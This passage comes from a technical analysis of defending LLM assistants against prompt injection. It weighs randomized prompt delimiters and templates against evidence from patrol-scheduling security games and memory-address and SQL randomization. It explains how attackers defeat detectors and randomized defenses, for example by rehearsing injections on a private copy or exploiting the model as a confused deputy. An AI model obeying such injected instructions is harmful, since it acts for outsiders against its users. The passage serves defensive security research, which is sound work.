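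DataSentinel also had trouble with unfamiliar data. *PromptSleuth* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, reports that on one part of its benchmark DataSentinel flagged 40% of harmless inputs and missed 55% of attacks. On another part, DataSentinel flagged every harmless input and missed 28% of attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. That last result is a fairly weak criticism, since DataSentinel was trained for a different task.

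The adaptive results are the most serious because the minimax training was meant to make the detector resist adaptive attackers. If the training search misses strong attacks, the detector has the same weakness as a defense built from an incomplete list of attacks.

### Auditing, testing and repair

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games to allocate limited oversight. An auditor might randomly recheck some of the human ratings used to train a model, while a malicious rater who has partly learned the auditing policy decides which ratings to corrupt. An evaluator might divide reviewers between areas such as coding and medicine. A company with several models might choose which one handles each task, knowing that attackers will look for tasks handled by the weaker ones. This last game is the closest to choosing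 a prompt defense, although the defender chooses among models rather than prompt formats.

In each case, the payoffs depend on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender has covered it. Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, and they describe estimating the payoffs as an open problem. They argue that assuming a well-informed attacker is conservative, because a policy that holds up when part of it leaks should also hold up in milder settings. This argument is right for zero-sum games but can fail in others, as the five-draw version of Conitzer's game showed. It may also fail for an auditor who cares about the cost of audits as well as the damage from bad data.

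Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who finds and repairs weaknesses instead of hiding the current defense. They start with a finite attack surface, meaning a fixed set of *N* possible attacks, and make three assumptions:

- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being found.
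- The defender successfully repairs whatever testing finds before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

An attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>. Adding this up over all *N* attacks limits the chance that any of them is left. If *T* is the number of rounds until none is left,

$$P(T>t)\ \le\ N(1-\varepsilon)^t, \qquad E[T]\ \le\ \frac{N}{\varepsilon}$$

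The defender therefore eventually repairs everything with probability 1, and the expected completion time is at most *N*/ε rounds. This bound can be very loose. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, it is 100,000 rounds, but the inequality on the left implies at least a 95% chance of finishing within 991 rounds.

The assumption about ε is strong because it applies to every remaining attack at once. If all 1,000 attacks work at the start and each round finds at most one, they can't all have more than a 0.1% chance of being found. There are also vastly more than 1,000 possible injections, even counting only short texts. Repairing them one by one is infeasible, so the result is useful only if each repair covers many related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan analyze this case too. If each round tests one of 1,000 attacks at random and each repair fixes only that attack, their formula gives an expected completion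 time of about 7,500 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, the expected time is about 29 rounds.

The guarantee changes when the attack surface keeps growing, for example because models accept ever longer inputs. If each attack keeps some fixed chance of being found once it becomes possible, the defender will eventually repair every attack, but there may never be a time when all of them are repaired, and an attacker needs only one that works. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with a defender who repairs attack 1 in round 1, attack 2 in round 2 and so on through an infinite list. After any round, the attacks later in the list still work.

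With a randomized defense, an attack can be counted as repaired once its chance of causing harm falls below a chosen threshold. Blocking the attack in one retest isn't enough to show this, because an injection that works against half of an assistant's prompt formats would still be blocked half the time.

They then turn to how much the defender should spend. The leader buys a discovery rate *m*, for finding a weakness before the attacker does, and a repair rate μ, for fixing it after a successful attack. The attacker sees both and chooses a search effort *a*, which costs *c* per unit. If *r* is the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort, the attacker finds the weakness first with probability

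$$\frac{ra}{ra+m}$$

A successful attack is worth *v* per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. The attacker's first bit of effort therefore earns *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit. If this is no more than *c*, the attacker doesn't search at all, so the defender can deter attacks by making *m*μ at least *vr*/*c*. Faster repair can prevent attacks even if the defender gets no better at finding weaknesses. But if deterrence costs more than the losses it prevents, the defender does better to accept some attacks.

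Majumdar and Chavan chose illustrative values for their numerical examples and did not fit them to attack data. In their basic example, *m*μ is 1, the threshold is 4 and the attacker wins half the time. Doubling both rates would raise *m*μ to 4 and deter the attacker. They don't model random prompts, but *r* would be a natural place to include them. If randomization made each hour of the attacker's search half as productive, the threshold would fall from 4 to 2, and the defender could deter attacks with less testing and repair.

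### Random formats and measured payoffs

| Model | What the leader chooses | Does the leader randomize? | Source of the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorobeychik and Li | One of two classifiers | Yes | Formulas with assumed attack effects |
| Sengupta and colleagues | One of four web configurations | Yes | Expert scores for real flaws, switching costs set by hand |
| Li and colleagues | The next configuration and when to switch | Yes | The same scores, with similar switching costs |
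| Han and Zhu | A reply in each round of a chat | No | Jailbreak attempts on four models |
| *DataSentinel* | A detector's weights | No | Detection errors on test injections |
| Kim and colleagues | Where to use auditors, reviewers or models | Yes | No estimates |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Rates of discovery and repair | No | Illustrative numbers |

None of these seven leaders randomizes over prompt formats. Only two of the models have results from real attacks on language models, and neither includes randomization.

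Combining the two would take a large but manageable amount of testing. Suppose a developer has 20 prompt formats and 50 known injections, or 1,000 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, about 2,100 independent runs per pair are enough to be 95% confident that every estimated success rate is within 5 percentage points of its true value. That is roughly two million runs for each version of the model, and each new injection would add about 42,000 more.

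## What deployed security games achieved

Security agencies have used leader–follower games to schedule patrols since 2007. Kim and colleagues cite this record as a reason to use the same methods for AI. The deployments show that a defender can carry out a calculated mixed strategy day to day, but there is much less evidence that they reduced attacks. Prompt injection also differs from an attack on an airport in several ways that affect whether randomization helps.

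### From targets to a daily schedule

A security game starts with a list of targets, a limited number of guards and a set of payoffs. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, assume that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether a guard covers it. The defender's strategy then reduces to a coverage probability *c*<sub>t</sub> for each target *t*, which is the chance that a guard is there. If the attacker picks *t*, the defender's expected payoff is

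$$U_D(t)=c_t\,U_D^{\text{covered}}(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_D^{\text{uncovered}}(t)$$

The attacker picks the target where the attacker's own expected payoff is highest.

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one dog team. The defender loses 10 points from an attack on terminal 1 and 5 points from an attack on terminal 2 if the team is at the other terminal, and nothing if the team is at the terminal attacked. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If the team guards terminal 1 with probability *c*, the attacker's expected gain is 10(1 − *c*) at terminal 1 and 5*c* at terminal 2. These are equal when *c* is two thirds, and the defender then loses about 3.3 points on average, whichever terminal the attacker chooses.

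A fair coin flip does worse. The attacker goes to terminal 1 and the defender loses 5 points on average, the same as if the team stayed permanently at terminal 1, the best fixed post. In this example, randomizing without the right weights gains the defender nothing.

Each day, software then draws the officers' schedule at random from the mixed strategy. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two checkpoints and three roads, where road C matters much less than A and B. The strategy might be to check A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15% of the time, and B and C 15% of the time. Roads A and B would then each be covered 85% of the time and C 30%, which adds up to 200% because there are two checkpoints. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, but the software warns them if an override conflicts with these probabilities, because frequent overrides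 would undo the optimization.

Real games are much bigger. One for the dog teams at Los Angeles airport had 784 options for the police. The payoffs in these systems come mostly from expert judgment. In a test for the US air marshals, a week of flights in one region would have required 10,284 separate payoff values. The developers instead had experts score general attributes of flights, which cut the number of entries to 114.

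### Airports and flights

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) began scheduling vehicle checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport in August 2007, and dog patrols inside the terminals that November. The police had rotated their checkpoints with some random changes but never checked the same road two days in a row, so an observer could rule out the previous day's road.

Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches for up to 100 days and looks for patterns in the schedule. With one checkpoint and five roads, ARMOR's strategy gave the defender a higher average payoff than a fixed rotation or a random schedule that never repeated a road on consecutive days. They also compared ARMOR with uniform randomization, which gives every option the same probability, in the game models for the airport's dog patrols. Averaged over four games, ARMOR scored 1.11 with three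 dog teams, while uniform randomization scored −1.47 with six.

ARMOR's better result with half as many dogs is a modelled outcome. The simulation scored ARMOR's schedule using the same payoffs ARMOR had used to choose it, and the simulated attacker responded just as the model assumes. An optimal strategy for a game can't do worse than another strategy in the same game, so the simulation could only show how large the gap was.

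The field data are harder to interpret. In the 15 months before ARMOR, the checkpoints found 4 drug-related offenses. In 2008, with ARMOR in use all year, they found 30, and total violations also rose substantially. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions, since the number of checkpoints varied over the period, and Pita and colleagues note that the arrests did not come from a controlled experiment. Even a controlled comparison would have counted drivers carrying drugs or guns, who probably hadn't spent weeks studying the checkpoint schedule, as an adaptive attacker might.

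Jain and colleagues consider the agencies' continued use of these systems perhaps the most conclusive evidence of their merit. Officers could edit ARMOR's schedules and chose not to, and an assistant chief of the airport police told a congressional committee that the airport was safer, partly because of ARMOR. This is good evidence that the system was practical and that experts liked its output, but we can learn little from it about how many attackers changed their plans.

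IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) randomizes which international flights carry undercover air marshals. The Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use in October 2009, after an internal evaluation whose details it kept secret. The published comparison is a simulation that used a week of real flight data but hypothetical payoffs and marshal numbers. In the largest region, with 2,571 flights, a uniform random schedule achieved 81% of the payoff of IRIS's method.

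### Ports

The PROTECT system has scheduled Coast Guard boat patrols in Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system randomizes the areas each patrol visits, what the crew does in each area and when the patrol starts. Several routes often provide the same protection in a different order, and the system chooses among these with equal probability to make surveillance harder without weakening any target's coverage.

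The evaluation included actual patrol records. Before PROTECT, crews patrolled most on one day of the week and rarely on another, and on some days they visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. Afterward, the weekly dip disappeared and the valuable areas consistently got more visits. The measured improvement was in the patrols' predictability and priorities, not in the number of attacks.

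The Coast Guard also had a mock attacker team judge the port from a terrorist's point of view. The team concluded that deterrence had improved, but the published account gives no scores. Crews reported more illicit activity after the change, without additional boats. But the same team had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so we can't credit the random schedule alone. The Coast Guard considered Boston a success and began testing PROTECT in New York, and by February 2013 it was in use at Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013).

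People can mistake normal randomness for a fault. A user in Boston complained that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and suspected that something was wrong. If 60 patrols each start at a random hour, about two of the 24 hours will never come up on average, so the gap was normal.

### The train experiment

The best field trial took place on Los Angeles trains, where passengers must buy a ticket but no barrier stops them from boarding without one. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that randomizes where and when officers check tickets. The system faces many more opponents than a counter-terrorism system, since a large share of riders might consider skipping the fare.

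Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, tested a later version that could issue a new schedule whenever an arrest or a passenger needing help delayed the officers. Teams of two patrolled the 22-station Blue Line on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. They used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniform random schedules on 10, without being told which was which. Officers could also leave an unpromising location and request a new schedule from a better one. They did so on 8 of the 10 uniform days and never on the game-theoretic days, so their own judgment helped the uniform schedules in the comparison.

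| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures (warnings, citations and arrests) | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Officers on game-theoretic schedules caught 63% more fare evaders because the software sent them to busier trains and stations, where they checked 59% more people. The passengers they checked were hardly any more likely to lack a ticket (last row, calculated from the other two).

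This benefit is real, but it comes from weighting the locations well and has little to do with surprise. Both schedules were random, so the trial couldn't measure what randomization adds. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that 21 days was too short for riders to learn the probabilities and respond. The researchers also had no time to test a fixed schedule that sent officers to the most crowded places. Such a schedule might have done just as well at first, but they expect it would have failed later, as riders learned where the officers were.

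*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger exercise against simulated terrorism, with 80 officers covering ten stations. Observers filled in a questionnaire about security every half hour and, on 11 of its 12 statements, rated the game-theoretic schedule above a human-made one. But the officers always used the human-made schedule first, so practice may explain some of the difference, and the ratings measured only how secure a station seemed. A two-day test against ordinary crime led to five citations and two arrests but had no comparison schedule.

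PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans rangers' patrols against poachers. Kim and colleagues list wildlife protection among the fields that now use security games. Poachers return often and leave snares behind, so rangers can collect far more data about their opponents than airport police can about terrorists. Prompt injection is more like poaching than terrorism in this respect, provided the defender notices the attempts.

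### The savings estimate and the problem of deterrence

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. They cite two economic studies that both use models to estimate the benefits.

Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, estimated large net benefits for both the airport patrols and the air marshal assignments, but found large uncertainties about how much the systems reduced risk. They argue that analysts who assume rationality can value a relative increase in security without knowing how secure the airport was originally.

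The other study, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (von Winterfeldt, Farrow and colleagues, 2019), valued ten research products for the Coast Guard. The median estimate for all ten together was about $385 million, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were $54 million and $877 million. The products included tools for detecting explosives and predicting hurricane winds as well as for reducing the cost of harbor patrols, so the total isn't an estimate for security games.

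The savings claim therefore rests on estimates of what extra security was worth and what equal security would otherwise have cost. Neither study counted attacks that the patrols prevented. The people involved also had professional ties. Von Winterfeldt worked at the research center that, according to The Maritime Executive, funded PROTECT, and Milind Tambe, who led much of this work, co-wrote Kim and colleagues' paper. The estimates may still be right, but an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

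Jain and colleagues explain why they didn't attempt a long field study of deterrence. Researchers would have to alternate between old and new schedules for perhaps six months to a year, while the number of attackers, the economy, world politics and passenger traffic all stayed the same. Alternating would also spoil the experiment, because attackers respond to what they have seen over a long period, and someone who watched a mixture of both schedules would behave differently from someone who faced only one. Finally, the study would raise ethical and security objections, because it would knowingly use a schedule that the researchers believe is worse.

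Terrorist attacks are also rare, and an attacker who stays away leaves no record. We would expect a year without an attack at the airport whether or not ARMOR works.

Prompt defenses are easier to test than patrols because developers can send the same thousand injections to two versions of an email assistant without endangering anyone. They can measure directly what patrol researchers had to model, although the results apply only to the attacks they try.

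### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR and IRIS assume that the attacker always picks the best target, but real people often don't. In laboratory tests that Jain and colleagues mention, ARMOR's methods generally performed very well against human players, though the players responded in predictable ways that a different schedule might exploit.

PROTECT was the first deployed system to use a model of such mistakes, called quantal response. If *U*<sub>i</sub> is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, the standard version gives the probability of an attack there as

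$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

When λ is 0, the attacker chooses completely at random. As λ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to choose the best target. In the two-terminal example with a fair coin flip, terminal 1 is worth 5 points to the attacker and terminal 2 is worth 2.5. An attacker with λ = 0.5 would choose terminal 1 about 78% of the time, and one with λ = 1.5 about 98% of the time.

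An and colleagues adopted the model because earlier experiments had shown it predicted human choices in security games better than competing models. Nobody can measure λ for terrorists, so they considered values from 0.5 to 4 and planned for 1.5, which gave the best average result over that range. In simulations based on Boston, this schedule beat one designed for a perfectly rational attacker throughout the range. It also held up better when crews did not follow it exactly.

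The schedule for a rational attacker is sensitive to such errors because it makes several targets equally attractive, so covering any one of them less than planned makes it the best target. If the dog team in the earlier example reaches terminal 1 57% of the time instead of 67%, the expected loss from an attack there rises from 3.3 points to 4.3. Software has an advantage because it can follow the calculated probabilities exactly.

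Against prompt injection, planning for a rational attacker seems safer than planning for one who makes mistakes. A person choosing between terminals may misjudge the odds, but a program that tests thousands of injections keeps whatever works best, so a defender has little reason to expect it to make the errors people make in laboratory games.

### Do prompts resemble patrols?

Airport police randomize their patrols because they can't be everywhere. Software rarely has that problem, since a developer can copy an effective filter and run it on every email, giving each one a coverage probability of 1. An assistant does have to pick one prompt format for each email. But human reviewers are scarce, as dog teams are, so Kim and colleagues' proposals for allocating auditors fit the patrol model more closely than a choice of delimiters does.

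Attackers who write injections can also prepare much more easily. They can send test messages to a private copy of an email assistant for hours, whereas someone who has watched checkpoints for weeks still can't practice the attack. The danger is that this testing turns up a single text that works against most of the formats.

The planners in Boston could divide the whole port into nine patrol areas, while language models have what Kim and colleagues call a "vast and open-ended task space". But the list of harmful actions may be short. An email assistant might have only three dangerous actions: sending a message, deleting one or sharing a file. If a person can review only some of these actions, the developer has something very close to a security game, with actions as targets and reviews as guards. But the defense would then randomize which actions the person reviews, and could keep the prompt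 format fixed.

Patrols also threaten the attacker with capture. In an illustrative table by Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 points from an uncovered target and loses 10 at a covered one. Coverage of 75% is enough to bring the expected gain down to zero:

$$0.25\times 30-0.75\times 10=0$$

If failure carried no penalty, the attacker's expected gain would stay positive at any coverage below 100%. Many prompt injections are close to this case, because the only consequence of a failed attempt for the sender is one ignored email.

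But some deployments do limit retries and punish failure. A chatbot company can suspend an account, and an email service can block a sender whose message triggers a forbidden tool call. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure gets the attacker permanently shut out with probability *b*. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

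$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}$$

If *p* is 1% and the attacker is never shut out, the attacker eventually succeeds. If *b* is 10%, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 9%. If randomizing the prompt halves *p* to 0.5%, an attacker who is never shut out still succeeds eventually, but needs 200 attempts on average instead of 100. With *b* at 10%, the same change cuts the overall chance from 9% to about 5%. A modest benefit from randomization therefore matters much more in a system that shuts attackers out after failed attempts.

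The punishment works only if the defender recognizes failed injections, including those that produce an ordinary summary and no strange behavior, and the attacker cannot open a new account for free. Blocking senders also doesn't prevent rehearsal on a private copy, which may raise *p* a great deal before the attacker sends the first email the defender could punish.

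## Moving targets in computing and the arithmetic of guessing

Like most senders of prompt injections, people who attack software can usually try again after a failure. Operating systems have used random secrets against such attackers since 2000, when a set of security patches for Linux began to randomize memory addresses. Researchers later randomized processor instructions and database commands too. They also broke some of these defenses, and in doing so worked out how much protection a secret gives against someone who can keep guessing.

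### Secret addresses

A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered locations in memory, called addresses. Some programs copy a user's input into memory without checking its length, so input that is too long overwrites whatever is stored after it. The overwritten data can include the address of the code the program will run next, and an attacker who replaces it with a well-chosen address can take over the program. Address space randomization puts the main parts of a program at random addresses when it starts. The attacker then has to guess the right address, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

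A secret of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values. On 32-bit computers, PaX, a set of Linux patches, gave the position of shared libraries (code that many programs use) 16 bits of randomness, or 65,536 possible values. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this defense on the Apache web server, to which they had added a flaw like one in a real product. Apache handled connections in separate processes. When a wrong guess crashed one, Apache started another with the same addresses, so the attacking program could try the positions one by one. Over ten trials, it took control in 216 seconds on average and 810 seconds at most. One correct guess was enough because PaX moved the library as a single block, with every function at a fixed distance from the others.

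The PaX developers recommended combining randomization with a system that detects crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work. An administrator can't diagnose an attack in 216 seconds. A server that shuts down after a crash lets anyone take the site offline, and an hour of downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 at the time. Blocking the sender fails against an attacker who controls hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers and uses each one once. This last objection also applies to an email service that blocks the senders of failed injections.

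Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to solve the problem by offering at least 40 bits of randomness. At the speed of their attack, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years on average. Actual systems have offered less. *Oreo* (2024) reports 28 bits for ordinary programs on Linux, which would take about ten days to guess at the same speed, and only 9 bits, or 512 positions, for the operating system kernel's code.

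*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) compares memory randomization in Linux, Windows 11 and macOS. Linux randomized most things well, although a performance improvement in one kernel version made the positions of libraries much easier to guess. Windows and macOS often randomized program code and libraries poorly, and they re-randomized some parts of memory only when the computer restarted. Until then, an attacker who can run any program on the computer can look up a library's position in that program and use it to attack another.

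### Secret instructions and keywords

Instruction set randomization hides the encoding of a program's instructions. In a common version, the system scrambles each byte of the program with a random key and unscrambles it just before the processor runs it. If an attacker inserts code without knowing the key, unscrambling turns the code into nonsense, which usually crashes the program.

A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, too many to try over a network. In 2005, Sovarel, Evans and Paul showed in *Where's the FEEB?* that an attacker can recover the key one byte at a time if the server's reaction reveals whether a guessed byte is right. Four bytes then take at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses in the simplest case. In their tests, recovering 100 bytes of a longer key took 8,636 attempts and about six minutes on average. They calculated that 100 bytes were enough to run a self-spreading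 worm.

The six-minute figure comes from a weakened target. Sovarel and colleagues wrote the vulnerable server themselves and switched off address randomization. They also had to modify RISE, the defense they were testing, because the original gave each process its own key for the relevant part of memory. They describe the original as largely invulnerable to their attack. The experiment shows that a long key can offer little protection if it stays the same after failed guesses and attackers can test guesses at it piece by piece.

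A year earlier, Boyd and Keromytis applied the same idea to SQL injection in *SQLrand*. Their tool appends a secret number to every SQL keyword in an application's own queries, so "select" might become "select123". A proxy between the application and the database checks the keywords, removes the numbers and passes the query on. If an attacker types ordinary SQL into a web form, the proxy's parser doesn't recognize the keywords and rejects the query. The tool blocked the injections Boyd and Keromytis tried against two real web applications, phpBB and PHP-Nuke, and added at most about 6.5 milliseconds to a query.

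The test on phpBB also exposed the secret number attached to the query's keywords. By default, phpBB showed the user any query that returned no results, which included blocked queries. The developer had written the number into the application's code, so an attacker could have used it until someone changed it.

SQLrand also required developers to convert their queries. Perkins, Eikenberry and Coglio (2016) considered this unrealistic for the large amount of existing SQL code, some of which has no source code available. Parameterized queries need no secret, so there is none to leak.

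### How many guesses it takes

Suppose a secret has *k* equally likely values, and each guess tells the attacker only whether it was right. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker never has to try the same value twice. The correct value is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list, so each guess from the first to the *k*th has the same chance, 1/*k*, of being the one that succeeds. For the third guess, for example, the first two have to miss:

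$$\frac{k-1}{k}\times\frac{k-2}{k-1}\times\frac{1}{k-2}=\frac{1}{k}$$

The average number of guesses is therefore

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{k}=\frac{k+1}{2}$$

Now suppose the defender draws a new value after every guess. Past failures no longer rule anything out, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/*k*. Let *E* be the average number of guesses. The attacker always makes one guess, and with probability 1 − 1/*k* is then back at the start:

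$$E = 1+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E=k$$

Re-randomization multiplies the average number of guesses by 2*k*/(*k* + 1), which is always less than 2. With a list of 100 delimiters, the average rises from 50.5 to 100. Shacham and colleagues, who made this calculation for memory addresses, describe the gain as at most one bit, because a fixed secret that is one bit longer also doubles the work.

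The gain is even smaller against an attacker who gets only a few attempts. The PaX documentation gives the chance of success within *m* guesses:

$$\frac{m}{k}\ \text{ for a fixed secret}, \qquad 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^m\ \text{ with a new secret each time}$$

With 100 delimiters and five guesses, the two chances are 5% and 4.9%. After 100 guesses they are 100% and 63%.

Re-randomization can even help an attacker who has only one injection. Suppose the injection works against one template in a list of 100, and the attacker sends it in 100 emails. If the assistant picks one template at random and keeps it, the attacker has a 1% chance of success, because either every copy works or none does. If the assistant draws a new template for each email, the chance that at least one copy works is 63%.

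Most attacks on language models aren't simply a matter of guessing one value, so it helps to state the result more generally. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{average attempts}=\frac{1}{p}, \qquad P(\text{success within } m \text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^m$$

The first formula comes from the same equation as before, with *p* in place of 1/*k*. The second is 1 minus the chance that all *m* attempts fail. If *p* is 1%, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, 69 for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance.

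The second formula overstates the attacker's chance if the attempts are not independent. For example, a model that ignores an injection because it has learned to recognize that kind of text will probably ignore the same injection in a different template too.

The PaX developers thought defenders had more control over *m* than over the number of bits an attacker must guess, which depends on the flaw and the attacker's skill. Defenders can limit *m* by reacting to failed attempts.

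### When changing the secret helps more

The factor-of-two limit applies only if the attacker learns nothing except whether a whole guess was right. Changing the secret can be far more valuable if the attacker has another way to learn it.

Suppose an email assistant uses a 40-bit delimiter, which has about a trillion possible values, and one reply in 1,000 happens to repeat it. Guessing the delimiter is impractical whether or not it changes, but a fixed delimiter has a 63% chance of leaking within 1,000 replies. If the assistant uses a new delimiter for every email, a leaked one has already expired, and the attacker's chance of guessing the next one is still about one in a trillion.

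This works only if the new value is unrelated to the old one. *The Illusion of Randomness* found that operating systems often place one part of memory at a small or fixed distance from another, so a single leaked address can reveal several more. A delimiter built from a counter or the time of day would have a similar weakness.

The change also has to come before the attacker can use the leak, just as an attack in Li and colleagues' game succeeds only if it finishes before the next switch. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (2011), Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight pointed out that attackers can automate the step from a leak to an attack, which leaves the defender about two network round trips to make the change. They thought changing this often would add too much overhead for most services. One system they cite changed its instruction keys every 100 milliseconds and ran 14% slower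 on average than unprotected software, an overhead that prompt defenses largely avoid.

Re-randomization helps most against an attacker who recovers a secret in pieces. If an attacker can check each byte of a four-byte key separately, finding the key takes about 514 guesses on average. If the key changes after every wrong guess, the attacker has to get all four bytes right in a row, which takes about 4.3 billion guesses on average.

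Less frequent changes help less. If the key changes after every 100 guesses, the chance of recovering all four bytes in time is

$$\binom{100}{4}\Big/256^4\approx 0.09\%$$

The attacker then needs about 110,000 guesses on average. Evans and colleagues consider such infrequent changes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success quickly passes 90%, after about 250,000 guesses under their assumptions. At the speed of Sovarel and colleagues' attack, that many guesses would take about three hours, compared with less than half a minute for a fixed four-byte key, but the delay is useful only if someone is watching the server.

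Evans and colleagues sort attacks into five types:

| What the attacker does | Benefit of changing the secret |
|---|---|
| Avoids everything the defense randomizes | None |
| Gets the program to apply the secret to the attacker's input | None |
| Guesses the whole secret | At most doubles the expected time |
| Learns the secret from a leak, then attacks | May stop the attack if changes are very frequent |
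| Recovers the secret piece by piece | Can be large |

### Attacks that need no guess

Attackers have often found ways to succeed without guessing the secret. Instruction set randomization does not stop an attacker who reuses code already in the program instead of inserting new code. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies a technique for reusing code even when the system shuffles it in small pieces. Neither form of randomization protects a website from SQL injection, which exploits the application's own logic.

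Sometimes an attacker can avoid guessing part of the secret but must still guess the rest. A conventional attack on Shacham and colleagues' Apache server would have had to guess 40 bits at once, but they found an attack that had to guess only 16. A developer who had counted all 40 would have overestimated the attacker's work by a factor of about 17 million. The relevant value of *k* is the number of possibilities the attacker has to distinguish, which may be much smaller than the number the defense can generate.

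Suppose a fraction *g* of attempts succeed without any guess, and the rest succeed only if the attacker guesses the secret. The chance of success per attempt is

$$p=g+\frac{1-g}{k}$$

If *g* is 2% and the secret changes after every attempt, the results are:

| Possible values (*k*) | Average attempts if every attack needs the secret | Average attempts if 2% succeed without it | Chance of success within 100 attempts if 2% succeed without it |
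|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 33.6 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 47.7 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50.0 | 87% |

Going from 1,000 values to a million makes guessing a thousand times harder, but it raises the attacker's average only from 47.7 attempts to 50. No secret can raise that average above 1/*g*. Reducing *g* from 2% to 1% would double this limit, so a developer who already has 1,000 delimiters should try to lower *g* instead of adding more. An attacker who can rehearse will try to raise *g*, and raising it to 50% would bring the average down to about two attempts, whatever the value of *k*.

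Evans and colleagues explain that when developers combine several random defenses, the numbers of possibilities multiply only if the attacker has to beat all the defenses at once. In their example, address randomization provides 24 bits, and the attacker can check guesses at an instruction key one byte at a time. Together the two defenses give 32 bits, because the attacker can't test a key byte without the right address. An attacker who doesn't need to inject code still faces only the 24 bits.

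### Parsers and language models

SQLrand's parser always rejects a keyword with the wrong number, and the attacker can't change that by rewording the query or adding a convincing explanation. Processors are a little less reliable. Sovarel and colleagues had to deal with some wrong guesses that looked correct from outside, but most caused a crash.

A language model has no equivalent check, as David C stresses in comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. The model may be less likely to follow an injection with the wrong delimiter, or none, but nothing prevents it from doing so.

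To include this in the arithmetic, let *r* be the attack's success rate when the attacker guesses the delimiter and *w* its success rate otherwise. With a new delimiter for every attempt, the overall rate is

$$p=\frac{r}{k}+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)w$$

Wang and colleagues use a formula of this kind for prompt delimiters. For SQLrand, *w* is zero for any injection that needs an SQL keyword, so a larger *k* can make *p* as small as the developer likes. For a language model, *p* approaches *w* as *k* grows. If *r* is 60% and *w* is 5%, the attack succeeds about 5.1% of the time with 1,000 delimiters and 5% with a million. Keeping the delimiter secret can reduce the success rate by a factor of at most *r*/*w*, which is 12 here but would be only about 1.1 if *w* were 55%.

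Evans and colleagues' second type of attack, which exploits a "confused deputy", also closely resembles prompt injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone without the necessary privileges can trick into using its own privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". When a model follows an injected instruction, it already has the current delimiters and template in its input, so the attacker doesn't need to know them and changing them more often doesn't help.

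Defenders also get less warning. A wrong address usually crashes a process and a wrong SQL keyword causes a syntax error, but a failed prompt injection may leave no visible sign.

Evans and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no secret. A server runs two copies of a program on the same input. If the copies use completely different addresses, an attack that depends on a specific address can't work in both, so it will make them behave differently. The method requires the copies to behave identically on harmless input, but two prompts with different templates would often produce differently worded summaries of a harmless email, so a monitor would have to decide which differences matter.

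David C's main advice is to use ordinary code to limit what the whole system can do. One simple rule is that a model processing text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. The email assistant could then read a message from the bicycle shop but couldn't send mail or delete files while doing so, even if an injection made the model try. Ordinary code can also check a random value and stop when it is wrong. In that case *w* is zero for any action behind the check, and a longer secret again makes the attacker's work grow with *k*.

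## Randomized delimiters and templates

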